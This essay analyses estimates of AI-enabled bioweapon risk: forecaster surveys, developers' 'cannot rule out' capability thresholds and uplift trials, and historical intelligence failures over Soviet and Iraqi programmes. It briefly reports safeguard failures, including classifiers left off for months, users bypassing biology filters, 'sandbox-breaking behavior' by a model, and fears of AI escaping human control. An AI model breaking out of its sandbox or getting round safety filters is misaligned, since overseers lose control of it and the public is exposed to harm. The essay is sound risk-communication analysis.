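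The 15 people who had best predicted the trial gave a median estimate of 0.18%. Their estimates ranged nearly as widely as the full group's, so skill at predicting a laboratory result did little to settle disagreement about the risk of an outbreak. Events in 2028 won't settle it either. Even if the true chance is 1%, there will almost certainly be no outbreak, and the person who said 0.005% will look as accurate as someone who said 1%.

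Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 didn't change them and nine raised them. Their answers were also much closer together than before, but they had seen one another's forecasts too, so some of this agreement may come from people moving towards the group, which doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

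Forecasters also said how the results of a future trial would change their estimates. If 25% of people with LLMs succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%.

These answers fit a simple calculation. Suppose that a third of the risk is proportional to novices' success rate and the other two thirds, such as accidents and attacks by experts, doesn't depend on it:

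- Fivefold increase: 0.3% × (⅓ × 5 + ⅔) = 0.7%
- Tenfold increase: 0.3% × (⅓ × 10 + ⅔) = 1.2%

The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, and group medians can hide very different individual views. But the calculation shows why a fivefold effect in a laboratory needn't mean a fivefold rise in outbreaks. It also shows that asking about accidents and attacks together produces an overall figure that understates how much the forecasters think attacks by novices would increase.

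The forecasters expected slow progress. They thought that 7% of people with LLMs would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right that 2026 models avoid several of the errors that held participants back, the 2026 forecast may be too low.

### Why another survey found 21%

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher numbers. The researchers, from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds in late 2025. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw the group's answers and reasons and could revise their own. They gave a 21.0% chance that AI-enabled weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm would lead to a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody took new precautions, and a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous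 capabilities would. Both estimates fell to 12% when the experts assumed that governments and companies would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

The main estimates ask about quite different events:

| Source | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic started by a very small group, over 10,000 deaths | One year | 0.15% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Outbreak caused by people, 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion | 2028 | 0.3%, later 0.2% |
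| Saeri and colleagues | AI-enabled weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm: over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion or comparable social harm | Five years | 21.0% |

The figures differ partly because they cover different periods. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year if the risk is constant, which is still roughly 15 times the 0.3% for an outbreak.

The definition of a catastrophe probably explains more. Saeri and colleagues set a higher threshold for deaths than the Forecasting Research Institute did, but a threshold for financial loss that is ten times lower. An expert could give a high estimate while imagining a wave of cyberattacks that costs $100 billion and kills nobody. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already exceed that amount every year. Severe damage to democracy or privacy could also count as a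 catastrophe.

The category also combines biological weapons with malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, nuclear and explosive weapons. The experts gave no separate figure for biology, and nobody can work one out from the published total.

Saeri and colleagues report averages, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the median is 1% but the average is 9.9%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the probability of extreme outcomes, where a few high answers affect an average most.

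The participants were also different. The study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describes a panel that included risk managers from financial companies, professors and staff of government AI safety institutes. They were specialists in AI risk rather than people with records of accurate forecasting. Some had put themselves forward, and they rated only risks within their own expertise. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that all of this may have raised the numbers.

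The form of the question may have raised the estimates further. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. People who are unsure may put a few points on every level, and someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% can't easily express that with whole points. All 24 risks received at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions, as one would expect if the format had inflated the estimates.

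Other surveys show how strongly a question's wording affects the estimate. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defined the event as one driven by AI that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave that a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. The same institute's published figures of 0.2% and 70% don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions.

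### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Critics can object that an estimate such as "0.15%" is mostly a chain of guesses, even though it looks like a measurement. Righetti describes how researchers in terrorism studies argued about this long before LLMs. Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. Because attacks are so rare, it is hard to tell from experience which of two such models is better. Many researchers in the field therefore recommend combining rough numbers with a written account of the threat.

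People also drop the definitions of numbers when they repeat them. The University of Queensland (2026) announced that the experts saw "at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI" within five years, but the experts had judged 24 risks separately and did not estimate the chance that at least one would occur. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", but did not mention that the catastrophe could be financial.

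Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) went further by using the survey in an article about engineered pathogens. It gave a 12% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and "another 12%" from weapons and mass harm, which could lead readers to add the two figures. Saeri and colleagues say the two categories overlap, and that AI help with a biological weapon could belong in both.

Researchers can contribute to the problem too. Saeri and colleagues caution that their averages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They also argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many frameworks for managing risk. That comparison is valid only if 10% is a roughly accurate probability.

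The best argument for publishing numbers is that verbal estimates are often worse. Righetti cites a complaint that much writing on terrorism makes predictions too vague to test. Calling an attack "unlikely" is also a guess, but readers can't tell whether it means 20% or 0.02%, or which assumption to dispute. A critic who thinks Righetti overestimated how many people would attempt an attack can change that figure in his model and see how the result changes.

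Very imprecise numbers can also be useful for a decision. Using an official US value of about $8.75 million for each death avoided, Righetti estimates the added harm in his laboratory and planning scenario at about $100 billion a year, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year and prevents even a tenth of the harm would be worthwhile anywhere in that range. Whether one that costs $50 billion a year would be worthwhile depends on where in the range the true harm lies, which the model can't determine.

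Righetti's estimate of 2,000 deaths a year is the median of his simulations, with a 90% range from 146 to 35,000. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for quantities with a few very large values, the average is about four times the median. An official weighing costs against benefits needs the average, so quoting only the median would make safeguards look less valuable than they are.

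Agreement between the published estimates is not strong evidence that they are accurate. Righetti's 0.15% is close to the 0.3% in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, and he says he didn't know that figure when he made his own. But he used answers from the same survey to estimate several of his six quantities, and he chose his superforecasters from its participants. If the participants share a mistaken view of how many people would attempt an attack, the estimates will agree but be wrong.

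## What do developers mean by "cannot rule out"?

When an AI developer says it "cannot rule out" that a model would help someone make a biological weapon, it means its tests no longer show that the model is below a danger level the company set in advance, not that they show it is above that level. In 2025 the three leading American developers all added safeguards on these grounds. The phrase describes the limits of testing accurately, but a reader can't tell from it whether the developer thinks dangerous help is unlikely or nearly certain.

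### How a threshold turns doubt into a decision

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, partly so that they don't have to argue about the standard while a finished model is waiting for release. Most frameworks separate help for people with basic training from help for experts:

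| Framework | Help for people with basic training | Help for experts, or with new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | CB-1: significantly helps people with, for example, a science degree to make or obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | CB-2: can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to new weapons |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
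| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Uplift level 1: helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | No separate level |

Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, had separate levels for amateurs and experts. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with what the tools available in 2021 could provide, so it can't count a new model as harmless just because last year's models already gave the same help.

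None of these definitions contains a number, and words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave each developer to decide which test results count. In 2025 Anthropic drew two lines for many of its tests. A result below the lower line would rule the dangerous ability out, a result above the upper line would rule it in, and anything between them was inconclusive. The company's rule was to apply the stronger safeguards unless it could show that the model was below the threshold, so an inconclusive result was enough to trigger them. Developers call such a decision precautionary.

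### The turning point in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with protections it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), including classifiers that monitor requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous information. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that Anthropic could "no longer confidently rule out" that its best models would help people with basic scientific training to develop biological weapons. The company had not concluded that Opus 4 definitely would.

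The evidence came from tests described in the *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the safety report that the developer published with the models. The tests included expert red-teaming, virology questions and a controlled trial of weapons planning. Participants in the trial had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts then graded the plans on a detailed scale.

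The internet-only plans scored about 25% on average. The plans written with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high, or about 63%, and contained far fewer critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of five times or more would indicate a significant increase in risk. It considered 2.53 low enough to keep the risk acceptable but too high to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

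The figure of 2.53 is a ratio of marks, and doesn't mean "2.53 times as likely to succeed". One wrong step can make a plan fail completely, so plans that score 25% and 63% could both be unworkable. The upper threshold of five times may also have been impossible to reach. If 100% was the highest possible mark, a flawless plan would have scored only four times as high as the average internet-only plan. Epoch AI complained in its review of biological evaluations that Anthropic hadn't made clear where its thresholds came from. Anthropic also didn't state exactly how much experience the participants had, which matters a great deal for a threshold about people with basic training.

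Still, the gap was large, whereas access to an LLM made no significant difference in RAND's earlier planning exercise. Anthropic presented its trial as an update to RAND's result. It acknowledged that a test of written plans is an imperfect substitute for a real attempt, which would require materials, persistence and practical skill.

OpenAI reached a similar position two months later, in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can use a browser and other tools to carry out tasks. In April it had said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known threats. It treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, its first use of that classification. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Google also strengthened its precautions that year, according to the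 Hindustan Times.

### What had changed since 2024?

The companies had sounded much less concerned a year earlier. OpenAI had concluded in January 2024 that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Anthropic says it saw no evidence of uplift in a small 2024 laboratory trial that compared participants who had Claude with participants who had only the internet.

The companies' wording changed partly because the models improved and partly because the burden of proof shifted. Within a year, Claude went from scoring below top experts on the Virology Capabilities Test to scoring comfortably above them. In 2024 the companies asked whether a study had demonstrated uplift, and in 2025 they asked whether they could show that uplift was small. OpenAI's 2024 experiment could detect only very large effects, so the company could not have ruled out meaningful help then either. Someone who reads "mild uplift"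 one year and "cannot rule out" the next may infer a larger increase in danger than the tests support.

Anthropic's laboratory trial also shows how differently people can use the same null result. It had only eight participants and used fairly basic procedures, so it provides almost no evidence about whether Claude helped. In 2025, Anthropic noted that everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the internet, and suggested that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many had thought. This is reasonable to note, but such a small, basic trial is weak evidence for this conclusion too.

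### Three wordings in one safety report

Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less emphasis on ruling abilities in or out and more on an overall judgement of risk.

The older uncertainty remains, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the same finding about help with known weapons in three ways. In the opening summary, Anthropic places the model at CB-1 and writes that it "could meaningfully help" a person with basic technical training. In the chapter on risk, the company writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as passing it. After presenting the test results, it writes that the model's capabilities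 "may cross" the threshold.

These statements range from "it does" to "it might". Anthropic applies the same safeguards in each case, so the difference doesn't affect its decision. But it affects outsiders, since a journalist who reads only the summary will reasonably report that the company considers the model capable of helping with a weapon.

Most of the tests behind the finding were done on a computer. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks about obtaining and designing a pathogen, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test it scored 0.58, far above the expert average. It fell well short on another test, about getting past the screening of DNA orders, which Anthropic plans to retire because it doubts that a good score means a design would work biologically. None of these tests measured what a person with basic training could do in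 a laboratory, which is much of what the CB-1 definition is about.

Anthropic rates the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons as "low, but still not negligible". In April the rating was "very low but not negligible", according to *CB Threat Models*, from the same website as the summary of the Mythos Preview card. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes the change to a failure of safeguards rather than to the newer models' abilities. Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and raised its rating for that earlier period. The gap apparently involved contractors, since The Next Web's article is titled *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

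A rating of this kind depends on both how much the model could help and how well the safeguards prevent that help. Either can change without the other, and a one-word rating doesn't show which one changed.

### Why Mythos did not cross the second threshold

Anthropic is firmer about help with new weapons. It determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2, mainly because of what experts saw when they worked with it. Biology experts rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4, and their median score was 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Of the chemistry experts, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for a world-leading expert.

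The experts found that the model rarely offered new ideas, presented plans too optimistically and sometimes guessed at important quantities. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught many of these errors, while others left them in their work. The Hindustan Times reported a similar pattern in earlier tests, in which Mythos and Opus helped people with doctorates work faster and write better protocols than they could with the internet alone, but every protocol contained an error that would have made it fail.

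However, the Mythos 5.1 card describes a test in which Anthropic and a partner, Frontier Design Group, asked five teams to plan a defence against an imagined crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. Every team had help from the model and from someone skilled at using it. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

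CB-2 is about whether a model can replace scarce experts, so this is close to the ability Anthropic says the model lacks. The exercise should not be treated as decisive, because it was small, it covered only planning, and a team with a doctorate in microbiology and a dedicated LLM expert is already unusual. Specialists also noticed a trade-off that the model had missed. But the exercise shows that whether a model can replace experts may depend on the task, which a single yes or no can't convey.

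An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model probably doesn't cross CB-2 but considered the evidence too weak a basis for judging more powerful models. It noted that fewer than ten experts may have taken part and that their grading was subjective. For a test of designing RNA sequences, it estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability. Its main concern was that Anthropic had reported no independent assessment of the biological risk, although it had let outside groups examine other dangers. OpenAI, by contrast, let SecureBio test GPT-6.2 before release.

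Outsiders can read Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the longer assessment on which the system cards rely, only with redactions. There are obvious reasons to withhold the details of a weapons plan, but the expert ratings depend on those details, so readers have to take the company's word that a plan rated infeasible really was. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside audit of these reports, but The Next Web notes that it has not done so.

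### The November 2026 models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards, in November 2026 and again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. The blogger thezvi quotes the main biological results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams had 16 hours to complete a research exercise. In the version on bacteriophages, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the weaker Opus 5.5.

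If 16 hours is two working days, the estimated speed-up rose from about 4 times to 7.5 times. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so an expert could save a great deal of time with the model and still end up with a plan that wouldn't work. The model also continued to exaggerate how new its ideas were.

thezvi agrees with the decision on CB-2 but calls such judgements "a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers many results and then decides without having said which result would lead to a different answer. This seems right, and it applies to OpenAI as well, since it has not decided what result in GPT-6.2's simulated genetic engineering project would be worrying. A test without a line can inform a judgement, but outsiders can't use it to check whether the company kept its promise.

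### When the threshold moves

The meaning of a classification also changes when the developer rewrites the definition. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover a model that could "significantly help" threat actors. Since August 2026, it has covered a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold.

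Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to say that it could not rule out its models having crossed the threshold, whereas the new wording lets it say that they fall short. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new definition considers only whether a model can replace experts and ignores other ways it could contribute to a new weapon. A model that makes ten experts twice as productive could bring a weapon closer without replacing any of them.

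Anthropic's new wording is at least more specific. "Significantly help" was so broad that it might have covered a good search engine. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model already had to perform like a world-leading expert or top research team to cross the threshold in April, so the rewrite may have brought the text closer to existing practice. Either way, comparing "did not cross CB-2" in September with the same words in April requires checking the definition used each time.

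Anthropic restricted access to some dual-use biology on Mythos 5 and 5.1, although it judged both models to be below the CB-2 threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post from June 2026, argues that developers now make many of their decisions in this grey area below the threshold, with no published rule. It proposes intermediate warning levels based on whether a model has removed particular obstacles to making a weapon. These would give outsiders more to check than a single high threshold, though each new level would need its own test.

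### What the phrase leaves out

"Cannot rule out" does not specify a probability. An assessor could honestly use the phrase whether they thought the chance that a model gives meaningful help was 3% or 90%. Even if a company reserved the phrase for chances above 5%, readers would know only that its estimate was between 5% and 100%.

Because "cannot rule out" is vague, colleagues whose risk estimates differ by a factor of a hundred can all agree to it, and the public never learns that they disagreed. Anthropic says in a footnote that the size of the risk, and even whether anyone can meaningfully estimate it, is a source of "healthy debate" within the company.

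The phrase can also stay true indefinitely, because no experiment can prove that a model gives no help. Once a company has said that it can't rule out meaningful help from one model, it can truthfully say the same of every more capable successor, even one that is far more dangerous. In 2025 readers could tell from the phrase that something had changed, because companies had previously said that their models were below the line, but by late 2026 they could learn very little from its repetition.

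"Cannot rule out" also leaves unclear whether the developer means the model with or without its safeguards. Most of the tests use versions that rarely refuse, while the public gets a version with filters. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the older Opus 5. An ordinary user of Fable therefore gets much less biological help than the scores for Mythos suggest, unless they bypass the filters.

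### An admission or an advertisement?

Some readers take "cannot rule out" as an admission that something has happened. In September 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* described Anthropic's report on misuse as the industry's first known admission of its kind, and said that researchers had used the company's models to develop biological weapons. Anthropic, however, did not assert that the researchers intended harm, and its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) states that none of the biological cases involved Fable or Mythos models. Readers could at least as easily mistake a company's statement that it cannot rule something out for a statement that it has happened.

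Others see the phrase as marketing, because a warning that a product may be dangerously capable also promotes it as capable, and strict rules for dangerous models could burden smaller rivals more than the company that asked for them. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its favour, though he was talking about AI policy in general, not biology. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that startups were among the company's most important customers and that a California law it had supported exempted smaller developers.

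On biology, Anthropic says its aim "is not alarmism" and that it is discussing an improbable event with very severe consequences. It adds that by July 2025 every leading developer's safety framework mentioned biological risk. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the companies share commercial incentives and many advisers.

Anthropic's actions are better evidence of its motives than its statements about them. Blocking biology questions annoys paying customers, many of whom are doing medical research, so the company has a commercial reason to avoid it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, mainly to reduce false alarms, while still barring virology and toxicology. Biology blocks fell by about another 40% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. If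 Anthropic had wanted only to make its models look dangerous, it would not have needed to build filters so strict that it later had to loosen them this much.

But the same facts show that commercial pressure can also push a company to understate a risk. Customers like looser filters and thresholds that new models don't cross. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends the remaining restrictions by arguing that skilled attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Its example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying a toxic part of snake venom. The example shows why dangerous work is hard to tell apart from ordinary research, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's restrictions separate the two correctly.

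Outsiders can sometimes check whether a warning is hype. After Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined the available test scores and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend, so the announcement reflected a real jump. Cybersecurity is easier to check than biology because a tester can run an attack on a computer and see whether it works. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test with a pathogen, so the public depends more on the developer's word.

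Vague statements also give governments little help when they must act quickly. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how the US Commerce Department, worried that Fable's safeguards might not hold, reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic withdrew it worldwide and restored it after the department lifted its restrictions. SecureBio fears that officials would improvise in the same way if a model gained dangerous biological capabilities, a risk they would understand far less well.

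### A more informative sentence

A developer could keep the honesty of "cannot rule out" and add what it leaves out. For a model like Mythos 5.1, it might write something like this (the percentages are invented):

> We think there is about an 80% chance that this model, without safeguards, would help a science graduate write a much better weapons plan than they could with the internet alone. We think there is about a 25% chance that, also without safeguards, it would make the same person at least twice as likely to complete the laboratory work, but we have not tested this. Our safeguards should prevent most of this help. We would lower the 25% estimate if a large trial with current models found little benefit.

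This specifies who would get help, with which part of the work, and compared with what. It separates the model's abilities from its safeguards, and makes clear that the company has good evidence about planning but little about laboratory work. Readers who disagree can point to the figure they think is wrong.

A company may have good reason to hesitate over the percentages, because they would be judgements and newspapers would probably quote them without their conditions. But the last sentence of the example doesn't need a probability. Before testing its next model, a developer could say publicly which results would make it raise or lower the model's classification, and outsiders could then check whether it did so.

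## How have governments described biological threats?

Governments have made serious mistakes by both underestimating and overstating biological threats. Western officials underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme for more than a decade, and in 2002 American and British leaders assured the public that Iraq had biological weapons when it had none. Officials who speak about AI today are more careful in their claims about what has already happened. But they mostly say that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, without saying how likely that is, how good their evidence is or what would change their minds.

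### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly enlarged its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to be civilian. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) gives the fullest history of the programme. American analysts suspected that a programme existed, but they had few human sources and couldn't easily tell a weapons plant from a vaccine plant in satellite photographs.

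In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there and asked for an explanation in 1980. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The United States also weakened its own credibility in 1981 by accusing the Soviet Union and its allies of using a toxin weapon, "yellow rain", in South-East Asia. Independent scientists found that many of the yellow spots were bee droppings.

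In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible for the Sverdlovsk outbreak. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the meat story plausible, went to the city to investigate. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about four kilometres from the laboratory before they fell ill. Livestock had died farther along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, a pattern that bad meat would not produce.

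American officials were therefore right about the outbreak, but they and their allies had badly underestimated the programme behind it. Its size became clear only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The British and American governments then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about the programme in private but said little in public, partly to protect their relations with him.

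Given this history, the absence of a known AI-enabled attack offers little reassurance. A programme with thousands of staff stayed hidden for over 15 years, so a few people in a rented laboratory could too, though they would be far more likely to fail.

### Iraq in 2002

Iraq had also hidden a biological weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, it told United Nations inspectors that it had never had an offensive programme, and it admitted otherwise only in 1995. Analysts in 2002 therefore had good reason to distrust Iraqi denials. But the Butler review, a 2004 British official inquiry, found that some assessments were an over-reaction to earlier errors, and that worst-case estimates risked becoming the accepted view.

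In a joint assessment from October 2002, called a National Intelligence Estimate, the American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They also judged that most parts of its biological programme were larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. They based this second judgement mainly on reports that Iraq had built mobile factories to make biological agents.

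Nearly all the evidence for these factories came from one man, an Iraqi engineer in Germany code-named Curveball. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports based on his claims. The Americans who relied on these reports could not question him. The Robb-Silberman commission, a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, found that the agencies had based their confidence about biological weapons almost entirely on Curveball. The Defense Intelligence Agency judged another supposed witness a fabricator in May 2002, but analysts kept using his information because nobody had withdrawn it.

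The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the 2003 invasion, found no biological weapons and no mobile factories. It concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

The Robb-Silberman commission also found that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by assuming that Iraq had active programmes and looking for evidence that it didn't. When they found little sign of weapons, they could explain this as Iraqi concealment.

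Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 also reversed the burden of proof, which is reasonable for a precaution with fairly small downsides. The agencies in 2002 used similar reasoning to judge what Iraq actually possessed, and their governments used that judgment to justify a war.

### How the caveats disappeared

Caveats disappeared at several points as Curveball's claims passed from him to the public. In 2004, the US Senate Intelligence Committee found that analysts had built new judgements on older ones without carrying forward the doubts about the older ones. The Robb-Silberman commission also found that repetition in the daily briefings for senior officials gave the impression of many reports confirming one another, when there were very few sources.

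The agencies removed more caveats when they wrote a public version of the estimate. In the classified text, they wrote "We judge that" all key aspects of Iraq's biological weapons programme were active. They dropped those three words from the public version, which turned a judgement into a statement of fact. They also left out an objection from the US Air Force's intelligence chief, who did not accept that Iraq was developing small unmanned aircraft mainly to spread chemical and biological agents.

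By the time US Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the United Nations Security Council in February 2003, the claim had become "There can be no doubt that Saddam Hussein has biological weapons." Powell held up a small vial to show that a small amount of anthrax could do great harm. Some CIA officers had serious doubts about Curveball by then, but nobody told Powell.

Something similar happened in Britain. In March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, called the intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy". In September the prime minister, Tony Blair, told Parliament that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". New reports had arrived in between, but MI6, the foreign intelligence service, later withdrew some of the important ones. The Butler review concluded that the government's public dossier relied on the intelligence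 more heavily than its strength justified.

Restoring the caveats would have helped but would not have corrected the central mistake. The Senate committee found that most of the major judgements in the classified estimate were themselves overstated or unsupported, so a speaker who quoted it word for word, including the words "high confidence", would still have misled people. American agencies later tightened their checks on sources and adopted standard terms for probability.

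### What Vogel draws from these cases

Kathleen Vogel, who studies security and technology at Arizona State University, argued in her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) that analysts of biological weapons focus too much on technology and too little on the people and organisations needed to make it work. Her case studies included Soviet anthrax weapons and the supposed Iraqi mobile factories. Such factories were technically possible, which made Curveball's story easier to believe, but this did not show that Iraq had the staff and experience to run them.

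Vogel returns to this problem in an essay for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, where she considers the use of AI to assess biological threats. President Donald Trump had proposed an AI system in September 2025 to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Vogel expects AI to be useful for searching scientific papers, purchasing records and satellite images for signs of illicit work. But an AI system can only use what someone has recorded, so it is poorly suited to judging tacit knowledge, and it has limited ability to infer what a government or group intends. Missing or false data would mislead it, and an adversary might plant false data.

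In the Iraqi case, a system that counted documents in 2002 would have found almost 100 reports about mobile factories and might have treated each as separate evidence. A system that traced each report to its source could have discovered faster than the analysts did that the reports depended on one man, but only if the agencies had recorded the sources correctly. Vogel recommends that people and machines do this work together, which seems right.

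Vogel's argument also applies to assessments of AI, since few tests measure whether a real group could recruit staff, keep a secret and keep working through months of failed experiments. She thinks AI-enabled weapons development is still a distant possibility but doesn't give a date or a probability. Her case studies are a better reason to study would-be attackers than to be confident about timing.

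### Two speeches by the head of MI5

Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, said little about AI and weapons in his annual speech of October 2025 and did not mention biology. He said that would-be terrorists were already trying to use AI for propaganda, "weapons research" and reconnaissance of targets, according to the text reprinted in Hull & Humber Chamber's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025). He spent longer on autonomous AI systems that might escape human control, and promised to choose his words carefully because of the risk of hype. The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) took its headline from this part of the speech.

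He was much more direct about biology on 13 October 2026. According to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, he described AI's potential to change the stakes on existing or new biological weapons as "Not yet realised – but the misuse case to which I'd attach greatest weight". Answering questions afterwards, he distinguished the concern that people with fairly little skill might gain dangerous knowledge if the safeguards on AI models failed from the concern that AI might generate pathogens nobody had seen before. He added that many terrorists had wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons for at least 25 years and had found them hard to get.

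McCallum separated what he knew from what he feared here, which the American agencies failed to do in 2002. MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. The most natural reading of "not yet realised" is that MI5 had not seen AI change what anyone could do with a biological weapon. The phrase could also mean only that no attack had taken place, which would leave open whether MI5 had found a plot.

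"Greatest weight" is ambiguous too. McCallum may think biological misuse is the most likely serious danger from AI, or he may think it unlikely but so harmful that it matters most. He also didn't explain why a danger he left out in 2025 came first in 2026. MI5 might have new intelligence about terrorists, or better models and the developers' own warnings might have persuaded it. In the second case, his statement would mostly repeat evidence that was already public.

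McCallum appealed to his experience instead. Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) reports that he said he was "not easy to alarm" after 30 years in MI5. That gives people some reason to listen to him, but they can't tell from it how worried he is.

Within hours, some news reports had dropped McCallum's most important caveat, "not yet realised". Rediff omitted it and printed his words "These risks are real" directly after its sentence on biological weapons. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* also omitted it. LBC kept it, and its headline also kept the condition that safeguards would have to fail.

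### One assessment for the whole government

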